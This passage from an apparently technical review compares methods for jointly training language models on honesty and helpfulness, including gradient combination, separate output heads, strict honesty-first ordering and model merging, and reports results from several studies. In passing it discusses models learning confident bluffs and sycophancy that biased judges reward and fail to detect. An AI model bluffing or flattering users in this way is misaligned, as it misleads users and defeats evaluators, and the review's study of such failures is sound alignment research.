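A count of disagreements also cannot detect a bias that affects both ratings. Human raters may prefer confident answers, and this bias can tilt a reward away from honesty. If GPT-4 has the same bias and no reference answer, it may rate answer A, the bluff, above answer B on both honesty and helpfulness. The pair would then count as agreement, even though both ratings favor the bluff.

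## Training on separate honesty and helpfulness losses

Training with separate honesty and helpfulness losses requires combining their gradients into one step. The simplest way is a weighted sum. Other methods are designed to find a step that reduces both losses, or at least increases neither. If opposing gradients cause the trade-off between honesty and helpfulness, these methods should produce better models than a weighted sum. Comparing the finished models tests this without assuming that the cosine between the gradients at one point in training predicts the outcome.

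Even a perfect method has limited room to improve on training with a weighted sum of the honesty and helpfulness losses. That training converges where the weighted gradients cancel. At such a point, called Pareto-critical, no small step improves both objectives to first order, because that step would also lower the weighted sum. Another method may reach a Pareto-critical point sooner or settle on a different compromise, but it cannot remove the conflict that remains there. Real training runs usually stop before converging, which leaves some room for improvement.

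### How the methods combine two gradients

In the earlier example, the directions were (3, 1) for honesty and (−1, 0.5) for helpfulness. With a weight of 0.5 on each, their weighted sum improves honesty by 3.75 and, as before, makes helpfulness worse.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses new weights at every step. It finds the weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined vector as short as possible. For two directions $a$ and $b$ with a negative inner product, the weight on $a$ is

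$$c = \frac{b \cdot b - a \cdot b}{(a-b)\cdot(a-b)}$$

In the example, the honesty weight is (1.25 + 2.5)/16.25, or about 0.23, and the helpfulness weight is about 0.77. The combined step is about (−0.08, 0.62). Its inner product with each direction is 0.38, so both objectives improve equally. The improvements are always equal when the inner product of $a$ and $b$ is negative, because the shortest vector ending on the line between $a$ and $b$ meets that line at a right angle.

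Honesty now improves by 0.38 instead of 3.75, so treating the two objectives equally gives up most of the honesty gain. The earlier fixed weighting of 1 to 3 gives nearly the same direction, but MGDA finds the weighting without a search and updates it during training. If the two gradients have the same length, MGDA gives each a weight of 0.5 whatever the angle between them, which produces the same direction as the plain sum.

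MGDA also tends to give more weight to objectives with short gradients. When one objective is nearly satisfied, its gradient almost vanishes, and MGDA can put nearly all the weight on it and stall. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tried to fix this with MGDA-Decoupled, which divides each objective's gradient by its current loss before choosing the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a large remaining loss and a short gradient gets more weight, because it is probably further from its optimum.

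This change removes MGDA's guarantee. Suppose the helpfulness loss in the example has fallen to half the honesty loss. The weights become 0.4 for honesty and 0.6 for helpfulness, and the step is (0.6, 0.7). Its inner products are 2.5 with the honesty direction and −0.25 with the helpfulness direction, so the step lowers the honesty loss but slightly raises the helpfulness loss.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, a method that combines the two directions using the developer's own weights for honesty and helpfulness, then corrects the sum. With weights of 0.2 on honesty and 0.8 on helpfulness, the sum is (−0.2, 0.6), which improves helpfulness by 0.5 and leaves honesty unchanged. The correction is another mixture of the two directions, scaled to a set fraction of the sum's length. Chen and colleagues set this fraction to 0.4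 for some of their models.

An older method, conflict-averse gradient descent, chooses the mixture that most improves whichever objective improves least. In the example, the mixture weights are 0.32 for honesty and 0.68 for helpfulness, and the corrected step improves both objectives by 0.52. This overcorrects, because the developer wanted helpfulness to count four times as much as honesty. RACO caps each mixture weight at the developer's weight for that objective, which lowers honesty's weight to 0.2. The step then improves honesty by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.66.

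OrthAlign, from Lin and colleagues, trains the objectives one after another and restricts each new update to directions that matter little to the earlier objectives. If honesty came first in the example, the method would remove the part of the helpfulness direction that lies along (3, 1), leaving (−0.25, 0.75). This step has an inner product of zero with the honesty direction and 0.625 with the helpfulness direction, half of what an unrestricted step would give.

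In a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train an adapter for the first objective.
2. Split the adapter's change to each weight matrix into ranked directions, from those that alter the layer's output most to those that alter it least (a singular value decomposition).
3. Free as many low-ranked directions as possible while a reward measure for the first objective stays above a threshold, by default at least two thirds of its original value.
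4. Project the gradient of the next objective onto the freed directions.

The protection holds only when steps are small and the first objective's gradient lies within the protected directions. Lin and colleagues' theorem also bounds how much a safety score can rise, but protecting safety requires a limit on how much it can fall.

Projection removes the part of the helpfulness step that lies along the honesty direction, even when that part would improve honesty. For example, if the honesty direction is (3, 1) and the helpfulness direction is (1, 2), their inner product is +5, so a step for helpfulness also improves honesty. Projection changes the step to (−0.5, 1.5), which no longer improves honesty. Bhandari and colleagues found almost complete transfer between honesty and instruction following, so projection may discard useful overlap between the two objectives.

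### MGDA-Decoupled on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues first compared the methods on a two-dimensional problem with two losses that share an optimum. One loss is shaped like a gentle bowl and the other like a steep, curved valley. MGDA-Decoupled came close to the optimum in 265 steps and the equally weighted sum in 1,201, while ordinary MGDA stalled. Since the sum also came close, MGDA-Decoupled saved steps but did not resolve a lasting trade-off.

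They then trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one DPO loss for each of UltraFeedback's four ratings. Each loss used all six pairs from a prompt's four answers, except pairs that tied on that rating. For held-out prompts, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the UltraFeedback answer that had the highest total score.

On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled won 56.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 37.1%, while equal weights won 56.3% and lost 37.2%. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points.

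| Model and training | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma, equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, before training | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 |
| Qwen, equal weights | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 |

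MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested whether each method differed significantly from the starting model, so their tests don't establish that the two methods differ from each other. The gap between the methods on Gemma's honesty is 0.4 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.6 points that each honesty figure would have if GPT-4o judged all of the roughly 15,000 test prompts.

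Equal weights also improved all four scores for both models, so these results show no trade-off under equal weighting that a better method could remove. Gemma's best honesty score (6.3) came from GroupDRO, which gives more weight to objectives with higher losses and ignores gradient directions. Training Gemma on a single label that summed the four ratings also gave a higher honesty score (6.0) than MGDA-Decoupled did, but it lowered helpfulness slightly below the starting model's score.

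Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback contains few conflicts and that DPO's pull towards the starting model dampens those that exist. They did not report the cosines between gradients, so neither explanation has been tested directly. The first is consistent with Kim and Lee's cosine of +0.61 on the same dataset. As for the second, the strength of the pull, $\beta$, scales every DPO gradient equally at the start of training and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so any damping would have to build up later.

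The honesty comparisons were also less informative, with about 47% of Gemma's ending in ties, compared with 6% for helpfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute this to honesty being nearly all-or-nothing and to creative prompts that involve no factual claims. The test also defined honesty differently from the training labels. UltraFeedback's raters looked for well-expressed uncertainty, while GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed that a response "should not tell lies or be deceptive".

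In one published example, the Gemma model trained with equal weights was asked why people shouldn't mention *Macbeth* in a theatre. It answered that doing so might spoil the plot, and left out the superstition that the name brings bad luck. This is a poor answer, but it is a lie only if the model knew the real reason, and GPT-4o cannot tell from the text whether it did.

### Results where conflict is common

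RACO was tested on objectives that conflict more, although none of its experiments trains for honesty. In one, Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. Human raters judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one was automatically labeled more concise. The two labels disagreed on 60% of about 93,000 pairs.

If disagreements were spread randomly, the two full gradients would initially point in opposite directions at that rate, but in the same direction at UltraFeedback's 18%.

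With unequal weights, the plain weighted sum generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also reached a better Pareto front on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B across five weightings, so a badly chosen weight for the plain sum does not explain the difference.

Another experiment balanced the quality of a summary against its faithfulness to the original post. This tradeoff is closer to one involving truthfulness, because a model can make a summary read better by adding claims that aren't in the post. RACO again had the better Pareto front on both models, and its advantage was largest when the two objectives had very unequal weights.

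On helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge that put harmlessness first preferred RACO to the weighted sum in 10 of 12 comparisons, with win rates from 48% to 70%. These two aims can also conflict in the reward model, before the language model is trained. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that reward models trained on both objectives often did worse than those trained on one.

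Gradient methods can therefore produce clear gains when the labels often conflict, which makes the tiny gains on UltraFeedback more informative. However, RACO and MGDA-Decoupled are different methods, and nobody has run both on the same honesty data.

### OrthAlign and its DPO baseline

Lin and colleagues report large improvements from OrthAlign on the harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness objectives. They trained versions of Llama-3 and Mistral-7B with helpfulness data from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmlessly, the helpfulness win rate and the score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, all in per cent.

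| Model and helpfulness data | Training | Harmless | Helpful | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral | None | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
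| Mistral, UltraFeedback | DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

Plain DPO raised helpfulness by 21 to 46 points and TruthfulQA scores by 13 to 24. It beat OrthAlign on TruthfulQA in three of the four settings. Nearly all of OrthAlign's advantage comes from harmlessness, where it gained 35 to 51 points over DPO. Lin and colleagues emphasise the average score, which obscures this difference. Their results are good evidence of removable interference between harmlessness and the other aims, but show almost no such interference between helpfulness and truthfulness.

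Training a model only for harmlessness or only for helpfulness can make it worse at the other. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3 only for harmlessness, its helpfulness win rate fell from 50% to 36%. When they trained it only for helpfulness, its harmless rate fell from 47% to 38%.

Lin and colleagues' description of the baselines doesn't say whether they trained the DPO model on one objective at a time or on all the data at once, and the interpretation of its scores depends on this. Their main experiment trains for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. If the DPO baseline followed the same order, its high TruthfulQA score is partly due to truthfulness coming last, and its low harmless rate is partly due to harmlessness coming first. Its high helpfulness score would still show that later training for truthfulness did not erase the gain in helpfulness. If the baseline was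 trained on all the data at once, the result would be direct evidence that an ordinary combined loss can improve both helpfulness and truthfulness.

Some of the truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback, whose overlap with TruthfulQA's questions may have inflated the gains for both DPO and OrthAlign. This affects the comparison between the two methods less.

### Separate output heads

A developer can also give each objective some weights of its own. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, did this with the output head, the final layer that turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B has a shared body and three heads, for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Each head receives gradients only from its own DPO loss, so the objectives don't conflict there,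 but they can still conflict in the body, which receives the weighted sum of all three.

When the model answers, a developer can use one head or average the heads' outputs. Shen and colleagues compared this multi-head design with two ways of training a single head. One pools all the preference pairs, and the other adds the remaining objectives to the DPO loss as a margin. They tested all three on the full set of UltraFeedback pairs and on pairs where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagree. The scores come from reward models trained on the same kind of ratings, and higher is better.

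| Training | Helpful, all pairs | Honest, all pairs | Helpful, conflicting pairs | Honest, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head, pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| One head, margin | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| Heads averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

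The starting model has the same scores in both experiments, which suggests that the conflicting pairs were used for training and the test prompts did not change.

With all the pairs, the helpfulness and honesty heads differ by 0.005 on each score, no more than the variation between runs. With conflicting pairs, the gaps grow to 0.015 on helpfulness and 0.010 on honesty, and each head is better at its own objective. This trade-off is real but small, and both heads still score higher than the starting model on both measures. The single head with a margin also improves on both, so separate heads are not essential.

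Opposing labels alone do not explain the pooled model's collapse, so it is weaker evidence of conflict than it appears. With equal weights, opposite labels cancel, which should have left both scores roughly where they began. Both fell far below that level, possibly because DPO constrains only the difference between two answers, so training can make both less likely and push the model towards worse text that appears in neither.

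Shen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train a model on the sum of the helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness rewards, weighted equally. This model lost honesty as it gained helpfulness, which is the more familiar pattern. Helpfulness rose to 0.676, higher than in any of their DPO models, but honesty fell to 0.292 and truthfulness fell from 0.189 to 0.146.

Another of their experiments suggests that this sacrifice was unnecessary. The model writes five candidates for the next passage, a reward model picks one, and the process repeats. When the reward model chose among the starting model's candidates for helpfulness alone, helpfulness rose from 0.575 to 0.671 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.405. No weights changed, so interference between gradients could not have affected this result. In terms of the covariance theorem, the starting model's more helpful answers also tend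 to be rated more honest.

With the same selection by helpfulness, the model with averaged heads scored 0.717 for helpfulness and 0.455 for honesty. Both scores are well above the PPO model's, although generating five candidates per passage takes extra computation. PPO may have reduced honesty because it optimised harder and so favoured rare, high-scoring answers, among which helpfulness and honesty may not be correlated.

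### Putting honesty first

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can always outweigh some dishonesty. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead puts a trustworthiness objective strictly first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. In the invented village example, the order would be B, C, A, D, with B first because it has the highest honesty score. A weighted sum that counted helpfulness twice would put A, the bluff, first.

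The Self-Priority Alignment method needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself for honesty and helpfulness, and uses these answers to write an improved one. The method keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores and the scores vary neither too little nor too much. It then forms preference pairs by the strict order and trains on them with a loss that gives more weight to pairs with larger score differences. This loss builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and needs no reference model.

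GPT-4o scored the results on HoneSet, a set of questions that test honesty.

| Training | Llama honesty | Llama helpfulness | Mistral honesty | Mistral helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 7.75 | 5.81 | 7.62 |
| Strict order, DPO | 6.36 | 7.81 | 5.72 | 7.62 |
| Strict order, SimPO | 7.74 | 7.72 | 7.16 | 7.77 |
| Full method | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.18 | 7.82 |

The full method, which puts honesty first, raised honesty by about 1.4 points on both models and also raised helpfulness slightly. Most of the honesty gain came with SimPO. Ordered pairs with ordinary DPO changed honesty by no more than 0.1, so the strict order cannot be the main cause of the gain.

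The filter also favours prompts on which honesty and helpfulness are compatible, since it requires an answer that is best on both. When every honest answer would disappoint the user, the method would usually find no such answer and drop the prompt. Huang and colleagues compared their method with averaging the weights of separately trained models, but only for harmlessness and helpfulness, so their honesty results do not show whether a strict order beats a weighted sum.

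### Little conflict, or measurements that miss it?

The simplest explanation for the small gains is that these datasets contain little conflict between honesty and helpfulness. Most labels agree, equal weights improved both scores in the MGDA-Decoupled experiments, and heads trained for different aims hardly diverged. Some disagreements between labels may not be real trade-offs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) separates informative conflicts, where an answer has less of one quality in exchange for more of another, from uninformative ones between answers of the same kind. Its examples mostly concern helpfulness and harmlessness, but the distinction would apply to honesty ratings too.

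Alternatively, the conflict may exist but be undetectable to the labels or judges used. If GPT-4 rates confident bluffs highly for both honesty and helpfulness, both losses reward bluffing, and no way of combining their gradients can make the model more honest. A judge with the same weakness would also score the resulting model as better on both. Shen and colleagues' scores came from reward models trained on these ratings, which would have the same problem. The TruthfulQA results do not depend on such a judge, but they measure truthfulness on multiple-choice questions rather than honesty.

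Gentle training could also hide conflict between the objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used a high $\beta$ of 0.5 because lower values made training unstable, and they started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. Their models changed only a little, perhaps too little to reach the point where improving one objective necessarily worsens the other. Honesty fell under PPO, which shows that stronger optimisation can give a different result on the same kind of data.

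In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each prompt and concluded that the conflict comes from the prompt, which limits the combinations of rewards any answer can reach. Their method raised individual scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness by 5% to 12.4%, with the largest gains in harmlessness. If they are right, a better way of combining gradients will help little on prompts where no answer scores well on both objectives.

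When GPT-4 rates honesty and helpfulness, the evidence favours the first explanation. Methods that target conflict make a large difference for harmlessness and for concise summaries, but very little for honesty. However, none of these experiments uses one loss for users' approval and another for whether the model contradicts its own beliefs. Those two losses should conflict on prompts like the brain-myth one. A fair test would need many such prompts and, as a baseline, a weighted sum of the losses tuned over several weightings.

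## Merging models trained separately for honesty and helpfulness

A developer can also train one copy of a model for honesty and another for helpfulness, then combine their weights without further training. Because the copies are trained separately, the two objectives can interfere only when the developer combines the weights. The result depends on the rule for combining them as well as on whether honesty and helpfulness need incompatible changes, so merging is not a clean test of incompatibility. Kim and Lee found that two ways of merging the same four adapters gave very different models.

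### Task vectors and weighted averages

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of adding task vectors to give a model several skills and subtracting them to remove unwanted behaviour. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\tau_H$ and $\tau_U$ are the task vectors for honesty and helpfulness, the merged model is

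$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\tau_H + \tau_U)$$

where the developer chooses the scale $\lambda$. Rewarded soups, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use as a baseline, are weighted averages of models trained for different rewards. With weight $w$ on honesty, the average is $\theta_0 + w\,\tau_H + (1-w)\,\tau_U$. Changing $w$ gives a range of compromises from just two training runs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends the same approach for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness.

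After one step of ordinary gradient descent, a task vector is the negative gradient multiplied by the step size. Adding the honesty and helpfulness vectors then gives the same result as one step on the sum of the two losses. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) uses this link between task vectors and gradients to explain why adding task vectors works and where it stops working. Over many steps the match gets worse, because joint training computes each new gradient at weights that both objectives have already changed.

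The scale of the task vectors can spoil a merge even when the objectives don't conflict. Suppose honesty and helpfulness both need the same weight to move from 0 to 1, and each loss is the squared distance from 1. Each specialist moves the weight to 1. Adding their task vectors moves it to 2, where both losses are as high as at the start, while averaging them gives the correct value of 1. Now suppose each objective needs a different weight to move from 0 to 1. Adding moves both weights to 1, while averaging moves each only to 0.5. A real pair of models probably contains both kinds of weight, so no single scale suits all of them.

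### Opposite changes to the same weight

Averaging also cancels changes that have opposite signs. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, proposed a three-step remedy:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and resetting the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and choose the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros.

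The table applies this to three invented weights. Trimming here keeps the two largest changes in each task vector, so it removes the two changes of +0.1.

| Weight | Honesty change | Helpfulness change | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

On weight 1, averaging cancels almost everything that either model learned, while TIES keeps the whole honesty change but discards the helpfulness change. The inner product of the merged change with each task vector is a rough measure of how merging affects that objective. For the plain average, it is 0.16 with the honesty vector and 0.07 with the helpfulness vector, so the merged model moves slightly in both intended directions. For TIES, it is 0.75 with honesty and −0.19 with helpfulness, so choosing a sign prevents cancellation but can harm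 one of the objectives.

A sign conflict is weak evidence that two objectives are incompatible, because Yadav and colleagues found such conflicts even between models fine-tuned for the same task. They also found that keeping only the largest 20% of the weight changes preserved performance across eleven tasks, so many of the opposing changes probably have little effect on a model's behavior.

### Merging by direction

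Singular-value methods look for overlap between directions in a whole weight matrix rather than between individual weights. Like OrthAlign, they split the change to each matrix into ranked parts. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output. Crisostomi's thesis shows that a few of these parts carry most of a task vector's effect, so a merge can keep only the strongest parts from each model.

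The parts that remain can still interfere. Suppose the honesty change responds to inputs along (1, 0) and the helpfulness change to inputs along (0.6, 0.8). An input along (1, 0) also triggers the helpfulness change at 60% strength. Task singular vector merging (TSVM) replaces the directions with the nearest set at right angles to one another. In this example, each direction turns outwards by about 18°, so an input along (1, 0) now triggers the honesty change at 95% strength and the helpfulness change at 32%. TSVM makes this adjustment after training, whereas OrthAlign restricts updates during training.

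### Yang and colleagues' specialist models

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed study of merging that reports honesty separately. They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups by what the labels measured, then used DPO to train all the weights of a separate model on each group. The group that covered both helpfulness and honesty contained only UltraFeedback.

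They tested honesty only on HaluEval-Wild, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their helpfulness score averages eight tests, seven of which have checkable answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding. In the eighth, MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates conversational answers from 1 to 10. They average this rating with the percentages from the other tests without rescaling it, so a full-point gain on MT-Bench raises the helpfulness score by only 0.125. The score therefore depends much more on the model's ability to answer correctly than on GPT-4's approval of its conversation.

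| Training labels | Llama helpfulness | Llama honesty | Mistral helpfulness | Mistral honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.79 | 53.50 | 41.70 | 62.17 |
| Helpfulness | 59.64 | 55.00 | 42.48 | 60.60 |
| Honesty | 58.98 | 54.67 | 40.58 | 65.20 |
| Harmlessness | 58.82 | 53.33 | 41.90 | 59.00 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 59.86 | 56.00 | 41.18 | 61.33 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 59.34 | 54.50 | 42.94 | 50.60 |

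Whether training for one objective helps or hurts the other depends on the starting model. Helpfulness training raised the honesty score on Llama and lowered it on Mistral. Honesty training produced a relative gain in helpfulness of only 0.32% on Llama and lowered it by 2.69% on Mistral. These results suggest that the conflict seen on Mistral is not inherent in the two objectives, because an inherent conflict should also appear in another model of similar size.

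However, the helpfulness-trained models' honesty scores moved by only about 1.5 points in either direction. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a single score is about 2.2 points. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces the error in the difference, but the apparent reversal could still be due to chance. The number of judgements is also unclear. If each prompt received one yes-or-no verdict, the scores would be multiples of 0.2. Scores of 53.50 and 62.17 don't fit this, so Yang and colleagues may have averaged several runs.

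The individual tests suggest that Mistral's loss of helpfulness had little to do with honesty. More than three quarters of the drop comes from two coding tests. On one of them, HumanEval-Plus, the score fell from 28.66 to 23.78, a difference of eight problems out of 164. On MT-Bench, the test closest to user approval, honesty training was followed by a rise from 7.55 to 7.76 for Mistral and from 8.25 to 8.45 for Llama. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these gains are uncertain, but they give no sign that honesty training made either model less appealing.

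The one large loss of honesty came from training Mistral on helpfulness and harmlessness together, which lowered its honesty score by 11.6 points. The same training raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered from 75% to 86%. A model more willing to answer would also fail more of HaluEval-Wild's impossible questions, where a model gets credit for admitting that it cannot meet the request. This could explain Mistral's loss, but it does not fit Llama, which became far more willing to answer after the same training without losing honesty.

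### Merging compared with mixing the data

Yang and colleagues then merged all five specialists in 13 ways and compared the results with three ways of training a single model on a mixture of the datasets. The simplest mixture used a fixed ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data. Of the other two, one selected data with a reward model (ArmoRM) and the other with a measure of conflict between datasets (Hummer). The table shows the honesty scores for these mixtures and for five of the merges. RESM, their own method, extends TSVM by reweighting each model's contribution to a layer and varying how many singular directions it keeps.

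| Method | Llama honesty | Mistral honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.50 | 62.17 |
| Data mixing, fixed ratio | 54.67 | 62.00 |
| Data mixing, ArmoRM | 55.50 | 61.95 |
| Data mixing, Hummer | 55.60 | 62.05 |
| Plain weight average | 57.78 | 60.60 |
| Rewarded soups | 57.55 | 60.71 |
| Model Stock | 53.00 | 61.81 |
| TSVM | 56.20 | 61.10 |
| RESM | 58.20 | 61.50 |

On Llama, 12 of the 13 merges raised honesty, and seven scored higher than any of the five specialists. On Mistral, every merge scored lower on honesty than the starting model, and all three mixtures scored higher than any merge. But the differences on Mistral are often tiny. For example, Hummer and RESM differ by about half a point, or roughly three prompts out of 500.

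The remaining eight merges form four pairs, in which one merge uses TIES's sign selection and the other doesn't. DARE and DELLA drop some changes at random, while Breadcrumbs drops the largest and smallest changes. The table gives honesty scores. Plain TIES is listed as task arithmetic with sign selection, although TIES also trims changes.

| Method | Llama, without | Llama, with | Mistral, without | Mistral, with |
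|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 57.33 | 54.33 | 61.01 | 58.73 |
| DARE | 57.00 | 56.00 | 61.05 | 59.28 |
| DELLA | 54.67 | 54.00 | 61.00 | 56.10 |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.33 | 55.50 | 60.20 | 60.04 |

Sign selection is designed to resolve conflicts between specialists, but honesty was lower with it in all eight comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same specialists and test prompts. One plausible reason for the lower honesty is that only one of the five models was trained solely for honesty, and TIES gives larger changes more weight when it chooses a sign. On Mistral, sign selection also raised the harmlessness score by about 4 to 5 points each time, as if it had moved the merge towards the specialist trained for helpfulness and harmlessness.

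### The claim that merging is better

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging models balances helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness better than mixing data does, based on the average relative gain across the three. For RESM on Llama, the gains were 1.4%, 8.8% and 34.7% respectively, so harmlessness accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

Even that gain comes mainly from answering more harmless requests, which counts as helpfulness under the definition used here. The harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench, a safety test, with OR-Bench, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. RESM raised Llama's OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, while its Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9.

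When only the helpfulness and honesty gains are averaged, merging still has a clear advantage on Llama but not on Mistral. On Llama, RESM gains about 5% and Breadcrumbs about 6%, compared with about 3% for Hummer. On Mistral, RESM gains 1.2% and Hummer 0.9%, while every other merge does worse than Hummer and the plain average ends 0.5% below the starting model.

The results of merging depend on the models being merged as well as on the starting model. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained each model on UltraFeedback, then on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, then on the helpfulness data alone. Llama's honesty score went from 53.5 to 56.0, then 52.2, then 53.2, and Mistral's went from 62.2 to 61.3, then 56.4, then 57.4. Both scores fell most in the second stage, which included harmlessness data, and rose by one point in the final stage. In this sequential setting, only three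 of the 13 merges on Llama scored above the starting model for honesty, compared with 12 in the main experiment.

Every one of these merges included models trained on harmlessness data, so none tested a combination of only honesty and helpfulness specialists. The specialists' datasets also differed in size and in who judged the answers. GPT-4-Turbo labelled most of the datasets, but people labelled one honesty dataset and Llama 2 labelled the other. Yang and colleagues also tried several training settings for each specialist and kept the best, which may inflate the specialists' scores. The study gives good evidence that the result of a merge depends on the model and the method, but it cannot isolate interference between honesty and helpfulness.

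### Keeping the specialists separate

Other researchers combine the specialists without merging their weights. In *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three copies of Llama-2-7B on helpful, safe and truthful answers, changing only the feed-forward layers. They placed the three versions of each layer side by side and trained a small router that sets how much each one contributes. The combined model has 15.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as one specialist. In the published version (2026), they report a 6.18% advantage over model-merging approaches.

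*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reprints scores from H3Fusion that seem to describe its specialist models, though the table does not say so clearly. On this reading, helpfulness training improved both helpfulness and honesty, raising the win rate from 14% to 67% and a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 19 to 27. Honesty training would have raised the combined score to 41 but reduced helpfulness, halving the win rate to 7%.

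The drop in win rate may reflect the format of the honesty data. The honesty specialist trained on half of TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are mostly a single short sentence. Short answers tend to lose comparisons on general requests, so learning to answer briefly would lower the win rate even if honesty and helpfulness were fully compatible.

Kashyap and colleagues also keep their specialists separate because, they argue, adding the task vectors would cause interference. Their results are hard to interpret. For their own Llama-2-7B system, the truthfulness score listed under harmlessness (80) is higher than the one listed under honesty (63). Their follow-up, *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026), has the same pattern, with 77 and 61. If these scores are for individual specialists, the one trained for harmlessness is more truthful than the one trained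 for honesty, which seems unlikely.

### Subtracting dishonesty or sycophancy

Task arithmetic can also remove a behaviour. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a language model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. The edited model produced less toxic text with little loss of fluency. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction, including reducing untruthfulness and hallucination.

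To apply this to sycophancy, a developer could train a copy of the model to flatter users and subtract its task vector. But that copy would also learn other things, such as how to hold a conversation, so subtracting the whole vector would damage those skills. One solution is to train a second copy on candid answers to the same prompts and subtract only the difference between the two copies, so that most of what they have in common cancels.

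*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) approaches the same problem differently, using two adapters for LLaMA-7B, an "expert" and an untruthful "anti-expert". The method extracts the part of the anti-expert responsible for its untruthfulness and subtracts a multiple of that part from the expert. The paper tests this on TruthfulQA, which measures false statements rather than flattery. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) addresses sycophancy directly, but it fine-tunes weights selected using the model's internal features instead of subtracting a task vector.

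Subtraction could provide a useful test of whether sycophancy and helpfulness are separable. If $\tau_S$ is the sycophancy vector and $g_U$ the gradient of the helpfulness loss, subtracting a small multiple $\lambda$ of the vector changes that loss by approximately

$$-\lambda\; g_U \cdot \tau_S$$

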